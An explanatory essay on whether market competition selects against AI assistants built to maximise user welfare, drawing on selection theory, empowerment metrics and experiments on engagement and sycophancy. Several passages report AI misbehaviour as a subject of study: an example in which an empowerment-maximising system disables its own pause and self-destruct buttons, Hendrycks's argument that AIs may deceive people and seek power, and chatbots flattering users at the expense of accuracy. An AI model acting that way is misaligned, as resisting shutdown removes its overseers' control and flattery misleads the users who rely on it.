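# Competitive selection against AI systems designed to maximise user welfare

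## What the question is and how competitive selection works

Some people who work on AI propose that AI systems aim at their users' welfare rather than at holding their attention, earning the most money or steering what they do. Anyone who builds such a system will compete with rivals who have other aims. For example, a person might ask for help with a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. One assistant drafts the letter, points to the relevant clause in the lease, and stops. Another drafts the same letter, then asks how the dispute has affected the person's sleep, offers to play the landlord in a rehearsal, and suggests a chat tomorrow to see how it went. The second assistant probably gets more minutes of use and more return visits. If the extra minutes bring in money that pays for a better model, the firm behind it may end up with most of the market, even if its users would, on reflection,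 have preferred the first assistant.

*User welfare* means how well a person's life goes by the standard that person would endorse on reflection. Clicks, ratings and return visits are evidence of welfare, but they can be poor evidence. *Empowerment* is a person's ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes they might want, and computer scientists have proposed formal measures of it. An assistant that hides betting sites from a problem gambler may increase that person's welfare while reducing their empowerment. *Engagement* is the measured use of a system, such as time spent, messages sent or how often users return. *Control* is the power of whoever runs the system, whether a firm or a government, to steer what users do and to make it hard for them to leave or object.

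Engagement and welfare can coincide. Someone learning Portuguese benefits from coming back to a tutor every day, and some of the people with broken boilers are lonely and would be glad, on reflection, of the longer conversation. A firm that aims at welfare gives up growth, revenue or power only where the two diverge, and the amount it gives up is the *welfare penalty*. In principle the penalty could be large or trivial, or even negative, since people may pay more for a product they trust.

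### The conditions for selection

*Competitive selection* is the process by which designs that win more users, money or power spread and others become less common, whether or not anyone intends it. In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual conditions for natural selection. The members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and some kinds must spread faster than others (unequal spread). Because these conditions don't require genes, Dan Hendrycks could apply them to software in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

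AI products easily meet the conditions for selection. They vary because firms train their models differently, give them different standing instructions, and can test two versions on different users to see which does better. They inherit traits because developers often build a new model from the old one's code, data and user ratings. Hendrycks points out that even when developers train a model from scratch, they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. Firms also copy traits from rivals, as other apps did with TikTok's addictive short clips. And some assistants gain users faster than others.

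Firms differ in what they sell, who owns them and what their managers measure. They pass on habits through staff and internal rules, and they grow at different rates or go bankrupt. States fit this pattern least well, because there are only about two hundred of them, they rarely disappear, and they have no offspring in any ordinary sense. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich list empires and human societies among the marginal cases of natural selection, because they grow at different rates without clearly reproducing. Selection among states has to work mostly through growth, conquest and governments copying one another, and luck will play a larger part because there are so few states.

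Boudry and Friederich argue that when developers share improvements freely across product lines, the lines of descent tangle and natural selection becomes a weaker explanation. That seems right for complex traits that build up slowly, but copying makes a single profitable feature spread faster. Hendrycks describes how Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome. Microsoft retired it in 2022, having already moved on to Edge, a browser that now uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. The firm survived the loss of its product by adopting its rival's design. A firm that starts out with a welfare aim can likewise survive by dropping that aim, so a market could lose all its welfare-maximising assistants without any firm going bankrupt.

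Competition can reduce user welfare even if nobody selects against it directly. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) charged AI agents in a small simulated market only for the length of their output. The population's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote less also reasoned less. User welfare could fall in the same way if it is correlated with a trait that costs money.

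### Losing users, losing revenue, losing the business

Designing an AI system to maximise user welfare might cause a firm to lose users, lose revenue or go out of business, or it might drive the design out of the market. These are different claims, but people often cite evidence for one as if it settled another.

An experiment showing that people rate flattering answers above blunt ones would be only weak evidence about which product users will choose, because rating two answers side by side is different from choosing a product to live with for a year. It would not show how flattery affects revenue. A firm can lose minutes of use without losing customers. If it charges a flat monthly fee, it may even gain, since every message uses computing power and a customer who gets the answer in one exchange is cheaper to serve than one who chats all evening. If it relies on advertising, less use means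 less revenue. A firm can survive a fall in revenue if it still covers its costs and keeps its access to staff, chips and capital, and plenty of businesses do that for decades with a modest share of their market. A firm with contented users and rising sales can still go under if it has to spend more than it earns to keep up with competitors.

"Welfare loses" could mean that an assistant designed for user welfare has 30% of the market when it might have had 50%, which would disappoint the firm that makes it and its investors. It could also mean that nobody can buy such an assistant at any price, which would take the choice away from everyone.

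### The arithmetic of falling behind

Let two firms start at the same size. One aims at welfare and grows 10% a year; the other does not, and grows 15%. After *t* years the welfare firm's share of their combined size is

1.10^t / (1.10^t + 1.15^t)

which comes to about 39% after 10 years and 29% after 20. By then the slower firm is also 6.7 times as large as when it started. Its share would take a little over a century to drop below 1%.

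This is selection in its barest form, and it matches the Price equation, the general formula for how a trait's average changes in a population, on which Hendrycks rests the three conditions. When copying is faithful, the change over one round is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the growth factor of whoever carries it, and the bars mark averages. Score the welfare firm 1 and its rival 0, so that the average of *z* is the welfare firm's share. The covariance is −0.0125 and the average growth factor is 1.125, so in the first year the share falls by 1.1 points, from 50% to 48.9%. The full equation has a second term for traits that change in transmission. A firm that quietly abandons its welfare aim would appear there, and it can move the average much faster than slow growth does.

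The effect of the penalty depends heavily on whether it recurs. If the welfare aim drives away 5% of users at launch and the firm then grows as fast as its rival, its share settles at 48.7%. The size of the gap in growth rates also matters, and in a young market it can be far wider than five percentage points. If one firm grows 100% a year and the other 150%, the slower one has less than 10% of the total after a decade.

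In practice, a lead matters more than constant growth rates imply, because it tends to help a firm grow even faster. Network effects make a product more useful to each person as others join, since developers write add-ons for the assistant that most people have, and colleagues share work in it. Investors may decide that only the leader is worth funding. Fixed costs also favour larger firms. Suppose that training a competitive model costs each firm $1 billion a year, and that each customer brings in $40 a year before that expense. A firm with 50 million customers makes $1 billion a year after paying for training, while a firm with 20 million loses $200 million. A firm that loses enough share may therefore fail even if its product is just as good.

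An invented rule illustrates how much this matters. The two firms keep their base growth rates of 10% and 15%, but each percentage point by which a firm's share falls below one half lowers its annual growth by half a point and raises its rival's by the same amount. Under this rule, the welfare firm holds 22% of the market after 10 years instead of 39%. It begins to shrink in absolute terms around the same time, and after 20 years it has less than half a percent of the market.

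The same feedback can protect a welfare firm that gets ahead early. Under this rule, the two firms grow at the same rate when the welfare firm has 55% of the market. If it starts above that, it keeps gaining market share, even though its rival would grow faster if the two had equal shares. Which firm was first, and by how much, can therefore matter more than the penalty.

### Where the idea comes from

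In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler speculated that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1950, the economist Armen Alchian argued that markets select profitable firms even if no manager knows how to maximise profit, so selection in this sense doesn't require intention.

In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to welfare. He observed that much of what makes life worth living takes time and resources, including play, art, idle conversation and perhaps even consciousness. If minds can be copied and redesigned, beings that keep these things could lose out to beings that drop them and put everything into growth. Bostrom thought this could be avoided only through coordination by a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level that could change which traits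 succeed.

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, made the idea popular and much more general. It describes what Alexander calls multipolar traps, in which people competing for one thing get a chance to gain ground by sacrificing another. Those who take it prosper, and the rest follow or fail. Everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before, but without what they sacrificed. Alexander gives four reasons why the world is not uniformly dreadful despite these traps: spare resources, physical limits on how far exploitation is useful, coordination, and the need for firms and politicians to please customers and voters.

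That last reason matters most for AI assistants. Alexander gives the example of a coffee plantation under fierce competition, which cannot let the quality of its coffee fall far because buyers would notice. But if a new pesticide raises yields and makes drinkers ill, and the drinkers do not know about it, competition pushes growers to use it. A user who cannot tell that an assistant is giving bad advice, or slowly making them worse at their own job, is in the same position as the coffee drinkers. Alexander also expects the protection to fade once machines do the work and firms no longer need human workers, a worry that later writers developed under the name of gradual disempowerment.

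Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that the essay seems to assume people are 100% selfish, when niceness would win if they were only 95% selfish. This doesn't refute the growth arithmetic, which depends on growth rates whatever people's motives are. It is a stronger objection to the rates themselves. If some customers will pay a little extra for a decent product, and some engineers will accept slightly lower salaries to build one, the gap between 10% and 15% narrows, possibly to nothing. The traps are also strongest where margins are thin, and a firm with money to spare can accept lower profits for the sake of user welfare for a long time.

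Hendrycks applied the argument to AI and concluded that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. One of his reasons is that constraints remove options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and more. Another reason, closer to the boiler letter, is that merely appearing useful helps a product spread, as being useful does, and people who train AI on human approval reward both. Most of his paper is about AI systems that come to deceive people and seek power for themselves. The argument here doesn't need that larger claim, because even a perfectly obedient assistant can be bad for its users if the firm that controls it earns more that way.

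Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks treats selection in general as if it were blind selection. Dog breeders also select, and many of their breeds are meek and obedient rather than selfish. On their view, AI is so far a domesticated species, because people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw, so the outcome depends on what those people want. They accept that systems which copied themselves and competed outside human control would be dangerous. How near such systems are is disputed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its outward behaviour and will miss rare failures. Their argument is about developers, but a customer choosing between two assistants has even less evidence, usually a handful of answers and an impression of how pleasant the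 conversation was.

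## What a welfare- or empowerment-maximising AI optimises

A student with an essay due in the morning asks an assistant to write it. If the assistant aims to satisfy present preferences, it writes the essay. If it aims to satisfy the preferences the student would have on reflection, it has to work out whether the student would then rather have the essay or be able to write the next one. If it aims at felt well-being, it picks the response that makes the student feel best, either tonight or over the whole term. If it aims at capability, it picks the response that leaves the student able to do the most afterwards. That could be an outline and some questions, or the finished essay if failing the course would end the student's degree.

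Each of the four objectives has defenders, but each can go wrong. Present preferences are the easiest to observe, because people state them and act on them. But a system that talks to someone every day can also change what they want, so it could score well by steering them towards things that are easy to supply. Preferences on reflection avoid this problem, but nobody can observe them directly, and a firm that claims to know them has an excuse for overriding almost any request. People can report how they feel, but a pleasant illusion also feels good, as the philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in 1974 with an imaginary machine that gives its users any experience they like. The economist Amartya Sen argued for capability, noting that someone who fasts and someone who starves may eat equally little, though only the first could have eaten. But a system that maximises capability could still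 leave a person with plenty of options and a wretched life.

User welfare is judged by what the user would prefer on reflection, while empowerment is a form of capability. Most of the mathematical work is on capability, because a system can estimate what a person could do without knowing what they want.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even with no bottle in sight, since a corkscrew adds to what they could do. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had turned this intuition into a formula. They treated a person's actions as signals sent into a channel, and the later state of the world as what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that actions can carry about later states:

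E = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here *A* is the action, *S* is the later state and *H* is uncertainty in bits. The difference between the two terms is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the outcome. The formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, so it measures what a person could do, regardless of what they actually do.

Suppose a lift has four buttons, each of which reliably leads to a different floor. If a passenger presses them equally often, the uncertainty about the floor is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Knowing which button was pressed removes all of it, so the passenger's empowerment is 2 bits. If the lift can reach only two floors, empowerment falls to 1 bit. Salge and colleagues show that when each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. Unreliability lowers empowerment,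 so a two-floor lift that goes to the wrong floor 10% of the time gives 0.53 bits. A lift whose buttons have no effect gives zero, however many floors it serves.

The empowerment formula gives useless outcomes the same weight as useful ones. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which a person has four possible goals and three moves. One assistant lets the person reach any of the goals. The other blocks every goal but provides a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the helpful assistant, the person can reach one of the four goals at any of the three moves, or none at all, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment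 would therefore block the goals and provide the switches.

### Scoring one person's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, build goals into the measure. A goal is a set of outcomes someone might want, such as being home by six. The AI system doesn't guess which goals a person has, because people's goals change and their behaviour doesn't settle what they are. It goes through a wide range of possible goals and estimates, for each goal *g*, the probability *V* that the person would reach it if they tried. The estimate allows for habits, mistakes, other people's behaviour and the system's own conduct. The person's power in bits is then

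W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over goals and the exponent ζ is 2 in their experiment. Four goals that the person can reach for certain give 2 bits and two give 1 bit, as in the lift.

The exponent matters when outcomes are unreliable. Suppose someone can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible prizes, so they can reach any of four prizes with probability ½. The sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, which gives 0 bits. A choice between two certain prizes gives 1 bit. A four-floor lift that goes to a random floor whichever button is pressed scores −2 bits, whereas Klyubin's measure gives it zero.

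### Adding up people and time

To combine people, Heitzig and Potham take the effective number of goals each can reach, *X* = 2^W, and score the whole group at

U = −(Σ 1/X)^η

where the sum runs over people and η is slightly above 1. The reciprocals give the most weight to people with the fewest options. For example, if two people each have a choice between two things, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the system takes away one person's last choice, that person's term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 however much the other gains.

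This protection can fail when there are three such people. Their sum is 1.5, and the system could take away one person's last choice and still improve the score by giving the other two more than four options each. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a general condition. If the formula uses *X*^ξ in place of *X*, no gains to *k* others who also start with two options can outweigh the loss of one person's last choice, provided that *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting one person against gains to a million others would require a ξ of about 20.

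In the 2025 version, the system adds up its expected future scores, giving later ones slightly less weight. Because η is above 1, a period of very low power lowers the total more than an equally large surplus raises it. The system maximises "softly", taking higher-scoring actions more often but not always the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham avoid full maximisation because their metric may miss aspects of power that it would push to bad values.

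The 2026 paper reaches similar formulas from axioms. One axiom is that adding a goal nobody can reach must leave a person's power unchanged. Another is that adding an all-powerful person must leave the group's power unchanged. Together with further conditions and some choices of direction, such as a dislike of inequality, they lead to

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξW)

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γ^t 2^(−ηP))^ρ]

*P* is the group's power at one moment, summed over people. *L* is its long-term power, summed over times *t* and averaged over possible futures. The discount factor γ sets the weight of later times, η sets how strongly *L* penalises uneven power over time, and ρ sets how strongly it penalises uncertainty. The axioms don't determine the values of these parameters, so somebody still has to choose them.

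### What such a system would do

Heitzig and Potham work out their system's behaviour in small models. A system that maximised Klyubin's empowerment would offer as many options as possible, while theirs stops adding options once the extra ones cause too many mistakes. The best number is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks what they want, so a larger ζ means fewer options. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best number is 19, but the person would then pick the option they wanted only a little over half the time, and few customers would consider that good design.

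The system also checks before acting. If a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, their discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 when the system obeys at once. It rises to 0.964 with one request for confirmation and falls to 0.958 with two. The 2025 paper, however, gives two as the best number. The system would also commit in advance to responding to certain commands in certain ways, since people plan better when they know what it will do.

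In one of Heitzig and Potham's numerical examples, an AI system's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits. The system disables its self-destruct button unless the person is very unlikely to press it. It also disables its pause button if the chance of a press at each step exceeds about one in eleven. A commercial assistant built this way might make itself hard to cancel, and its makers could sincerely describe that as empowering. Heitzig and Potham expect that such a system might also let people hold false beliefs about one another where this helped them reach their goals.

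The 2025 version was tested in a small grid where a locked door shut a simulated person in. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, open the door and step aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is a proof of concept with one simulated human, and the paper calls for tests with real people in large environments.

### What laboratories say they aim for

Companies describe their aims much more loosely. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company judges success by whether users leave having done what they came for, rather than by time spent or clicks. It adds that in many cases "less time in the product is a sign it worked". ChatGPT should help someone think through whether to leave a boyfriend without giving them the answer, and it should suggest breaks during long sessions. These aims mix present preferences (doing what the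 user came for), felt well-being (feeling "at your best" before a hard conversation) and capability (learning to think more clearly).

The post also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return rates measure engagement, so they can't show whether people come back because ChatGPT is useful or out of habit. OpenAI's answer is that people whom ChatGPT helps will want it to do more and will keep subscribing. In other words, it expects the welfare penalty to be zero or negative.

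Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, comes closer to what users would prefer on reflection. Under it, reliance on Claude is acceptable if users would endorse it after thinking about it, since someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the language of empowerment in July 2025, when he promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" to direct towards what they value. None of these statements specifies how much growth or revenue the company would give up for its users' sake, so it is hard to hold the companies to them.

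### Four behaviours that could cost sales

A welfare- or empowerment-maximising AI tries to finish sooner, because time spent with an assistant is time a person can't use for anything else. The power metric also discounts delay. At 1% a step, a goal reached after 50 steps counts for about 60% of one reached at once. Finishing sooner reduces revenue for a firm that sells attention. It attracts buyers who are short of time or pay for it, such as an accountant in the last week of the tax year or an employer who pays staff by the hour, but has little appeal for someone who opened the app out of boredom.

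**Disagreeing.** False beliefs make people worse at reaching their goals, and most people would on reflection want to hear about a mistake before it does much harm. An assistant that aims at reflective preferences or capability therefore has to contradict its users fairly often, while one that aims at how they feel in the moment may not. Users can dislike being contradicted enough to affect training. OpenAI admits in the same post that a 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable, and it withdrew the update. Candour appeals most to users when they can soon see whether the assistant was right. A programmer finds out within minutes that the code doesn't run, but someone who is wrongly told that their brother is entirely to blame for a quarrel may never discover the mistake.

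**Leaving decisions with the user.** In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. They used a language model to estimate how predictable each next stretch of text was in human-written programs, then trained the assistant to write the predictable part and stop once the continuation became too uncertain. In an 18-person study, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and participants accepted its suggestions 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the accepted text.

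This is the best evidence here that restraint can win customers, but the study is small, and its participants were well placed to notice the benefit because they knew what they wanted to build and had to correct wrong guesses themselves. People who delegate a whole project so they can stop thinking about it may prefer an assistant that decides everything, as may people who are frightened and want to be told what to do.

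**Weighing people other than the buyer.** Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helps one user in a small grid shared with a bystander. Depending on the assistant's aim and abilities, the bystander had less influence over events than under a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of layouts. The share was 96% for an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander in place, and 27% for one with the same abilities that maximised the user's empowerment.

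Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the version that maximised only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander, the bystander gained in 52% and saw no significant change in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, which is a welfare penalty.

The penalty could be much larger under Heitzig and Potham's formula. If a customer can reach 1,000 goals and a stranger can reach two, doubling the customer's options lowers the sum of reciprocals by 0.0005, while doubling the stranger's lowers it by 0.25, 500 times as much. The assistant would therefore work mostly for people other than the customer who paid for it. Heitzig and Potham mention a milder design that seems far easier to sell, in which the system serves its customer as long as total human power doesn't fall over the long run.

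An AI that considers people other than its user appeals most to a buyer who is responsible for a whole group. Yang and colleagues give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms. The manager may be delighted with it, but a company that buys one system for all its staff has good reason to want the rooms shared. Much the same is true of a hospital, a school or a family.

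### Whether anyone can measure welfare well enough

All these designs face the objection that nobody can measure welfare well enough to optimise it. Data contain little evidence of people's reflective preferences, and a system that strongly optimises a rough proxy will find the cases where the proxy differs from what it is meant to measure. Formal metrics of power have the same problem. Heitzig and Potham concede that their score depends on how the designer divides up possible goals. If the designer listed fifty kinds of shoe as separate goals and seeing one's children as a single goal, the score would mostly measure access to shoes.

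The measures also often differ on which state is best. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared three measures in 1,000 random simulated environments with 50 states each: empowerment, a score based on goal attainment, and how much outcomes reveal about a person's goal. Empowerment and the revelation measure had the same best state 58% of the time, but the revelation measure and the attainment score did only 42% of the time, even though the simulation excluded useless switches and scrambled controls.

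But two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. The state with the highest attainment score also ranked, on average, above 96% of the others on revelation. So rough measures may be able to tell a good situation from a bad one even if they can't identify the best, which supports using them as checks on a system rather than as targets for it to maximise.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose such a check for deployed systems. It compares how often users get what they wanted with how often a session would satisfy a goal picked at random. Suppose there are four kinds of request and the chance rate is 25%. If users succeed 90% of the time, outcomes carry at least 1.37 bits of information about what they wanted. If they succeed 50% of the time, the minimum drops to 0.21 bits. An operator could compute this from logs, given reliable labels for what each user wanted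 and whether they got it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against rewarding a system on this number, because that would corrupt the measurement.

A firm that wants to serve its users can detect serious failures, and it can ask people months later whether they are glad of the help they got. But a rival that maximises engagement learns within days whether a change worked, from data it already collects, while the welfare firm may wait months for a noisier answer.

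## Whether users choose the system that serves them best

If people always chose the assistant that served them best, a firm that aimed at user welfare wouldn't need to measure it. The firm could count its customers instead, since any rival that served people worse would lose them. This requires people to know which product serves them best and to act on that knowledge. Evidence from social media suggests that they often don't act on it, and the evidence from AI is more mixed.

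### When use rises and utility falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, begin with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who has eaten nearly all of them may want the host to refill the bowl or to move it out of reach, and the host can't tell which by watching the guest eat. If the bowl held salad, the host could safely refill it. The platform in their model is like a host who wants only the best for the guest but can see only how much the guest eats, so the problem they describe isn't caused by greed.

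The user in the model goes through a stream of posts or videos one at a time, and has a reflective side and an impulsive side. Welfare is whatever the reflective side gets out of the session. Each item is worth *v* on average for as long as the reflective side is interested, and takes up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item hooks the impulsive side, in which case the user goes on to the next one regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". The user's expected utility *S* and the expected number of items *T* are

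S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the session that the user wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items. The second covers the items after that, each of which takes time worth *W* and provides no benefit. If *S* would be negative, the user stays away.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.75. The user then wants four items and gains 1 from each. If the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, the results are as follows.

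| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| above 0.8 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Usage doubles while the user's utility falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises usage always leaves the user with zero utility. A platform that tracked session length would see it grow steadily until the user quit without warning.

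Moreishness isn't always harmful, because gripping content can also be better content. Suppose *v* = 2 + *p*, so that it rises with *p*. Utility then climbs from 4 to 5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. Use keeps growing until *p* is about 0.88, when the session is 11.5 items long and utility is back to zero. A firm that pursues engagement therefore benefits its users for a while, but it can't tell from its own data when it stops doing so.

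The user in this model is *aware*, meaning they take the impulsive side into account before they open the app. The model has only one platform, but an aware user offered two, one with *p* at 0 and the other with *p* at 0.75, would choose the first. It is worth 4 to them and the second is worth 1, even though their sessions on the first would be shorter. A welfare firm would therefore win more customers but get fewer minutes from each. A *naive* user, who ignores the impulsive side when choosing, would expect a utility of 4 from both. They would even sign up to a platform with *p* at 0.9, which would give them −5.

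### Self-control on social media

Real people seem to be somewhere between aware and naive. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. For three weeks, the researchers paid some of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of six kinds of app, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. This group's use of these apps fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

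The researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting themselves daily limits, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and their phone use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People who pay to limit their own phone use know they have a problem with self-control, but participants also kept underestimating how much they would use their phones, so they didn't know how large the problem was.

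In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that 31% of social media use results from self-control problems, or 48 minutes a day on average. The figure was below 10 minutes for 22% of participants and above 100 minutes for 13%.

At $4.20 for three weeks, the tool would be worth about $73 a year to the average participant, so a firm could in principle make money by helping people limit their use. But most phones and platforms already offer time limits, and few people use them, partly because they are hard to find in settings menus. The experiment guided people through setting the limits, and a welfare firm can't assume that customers who would welcome limits will look for them on their own.

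People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American users about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users run from $50 billion to more than $300 billion. Some of that value may be an illusion, since people also stay on a platform because everyone they know is there. But even someone who is right to prefer an app to no app can be better off with a version that takes less of their time.

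The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos dominated social media, and its participants were volunteers who had answered Facebook advertisements. Reweighting the sample to match the American population raises the estimated effect of self-control problems, so 31% may be too low.

There is less evidence about chatbots. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) examines posts by users of Character.AI, a service for role-play with invented characters. Some of them call their use an addiction, and one reported spending every break on it and skipping classes. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) distinguishes three types, which are escapist role-play, artificial companionship and endless questioning, but acknowledges that critics see too little evidence of real impairment to call any of them addiction. These accounts show that some people use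 chatbots more than they want to, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because people who write about their overuse are not typical users.

### Two experiments on flattery

An assistant can attract people against their interests by flattering them, even if it isn't habit-forming. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Two large sets of experiments gave conflicting results on whether people want more of it.

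In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and 1,604 people. They gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer of each post had behaved badly, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

In the most realistic experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who got the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. They also came away about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. An experiment with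 invented quarrels gave similar results, as did another that the researchers added when *Science* published the work, bringing the total to 2,405 participants. The researchers conclude that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, because the behaviour that causes harm also attracts users.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They gave each of 1,500 Americans ten tasks from a set of 30, such as estimating a tax bill, investing money or sharing it with a stranger. For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. In most tasks, they then talked to one of two chatbots for about three minutes before deciding. One chatbot was designed to behave like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic,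 as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the extra instruction, the figure was 77%.

After each conversation, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. One of these choices took effect for a randomly chosen 1% of participants. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They also asked to have it again 1.5 percentage points less often, from a base of about 65%, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. By comparison, using a newer underlying model (GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o) raised requests for the same chatbot by 5.6 percentage points.

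Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model, on average, raised more points for the option the user was leaning towards than against it, but none was as sycophantic as the researchers' more flattering chatbot. Sycophancy has not risen or fallen significantly since 2024, though it should have risen if firms were winning customers by flattering them more than their rivals did.

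Their ordinary chatbot also helped people somewhat despite its flattery. After talking to it, participants who had initially leaned in opposite directions made decisions that were closer together by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they were more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Most of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the conversations to push people further apart. The extra flattery removed most of this convergence. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to take their side and discount what it tells them accordingly, which would make them aware users in the sense above. The effect was larger among people who use AI at least once a week, which supports this explanation. But frequent users differ from other people in many ways, so this is weak evidence that people learn from experience to discount flattery.

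### Why the results differ

Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of people's behaviour about as often as commercial models do with one that condemned it. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a chatbot that flattered people about as much as commercial models do with one that flattered them much more. Both results can be right if people prefer more flattery up to about the level that firms already supply, and beyond that are indifferent or prefer less. Cheng and colleagues did not test a neutral chatbot, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval.

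The tasks also differ. Someone estimating a tax bill for a cash bonus wants the right answer, and loses money if the chatbot flatters them into a wrong one. After falling out with a friend, a person may want sympathy as much as advice, and may never learn that the advice was bad. When Conlon and Schwardmann's participants could say which tasks they wanted AI for, they asked for it more often in tasks with a right answer and less often in moral ones.

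Finally, Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely they were to use the chatbot again. The rating had no consequences for them, and most people like to be polite about something that has just been nice to them. Conlon and Schwardmann's question is slightly better evidence because the answer could have consequences, but it counted for only one participant in a hundred, who got a few minutes with a preferred chatbot.

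*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. In the study, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled chatbots: one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to go on talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. So people can prefer flattery even when the alternative isn't condemnation, at least on personal topics.

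This doesn't contradict Conlon and Schwardmann, because Ibrahim and colleagues had removed approving remarks from the neutral chatbot's replies, which made it less flattering than the assistants people normally use. None of these experiments gave people a choice with real consequences between ordinary and extra flattery about a personal quarrel. That comparison would show whether the type of task or the level of flattery matters more.

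The same result is also fairly good news for a firm that designs its AI to maximise user welfare, because even on personal topics, 45% of participants preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them.
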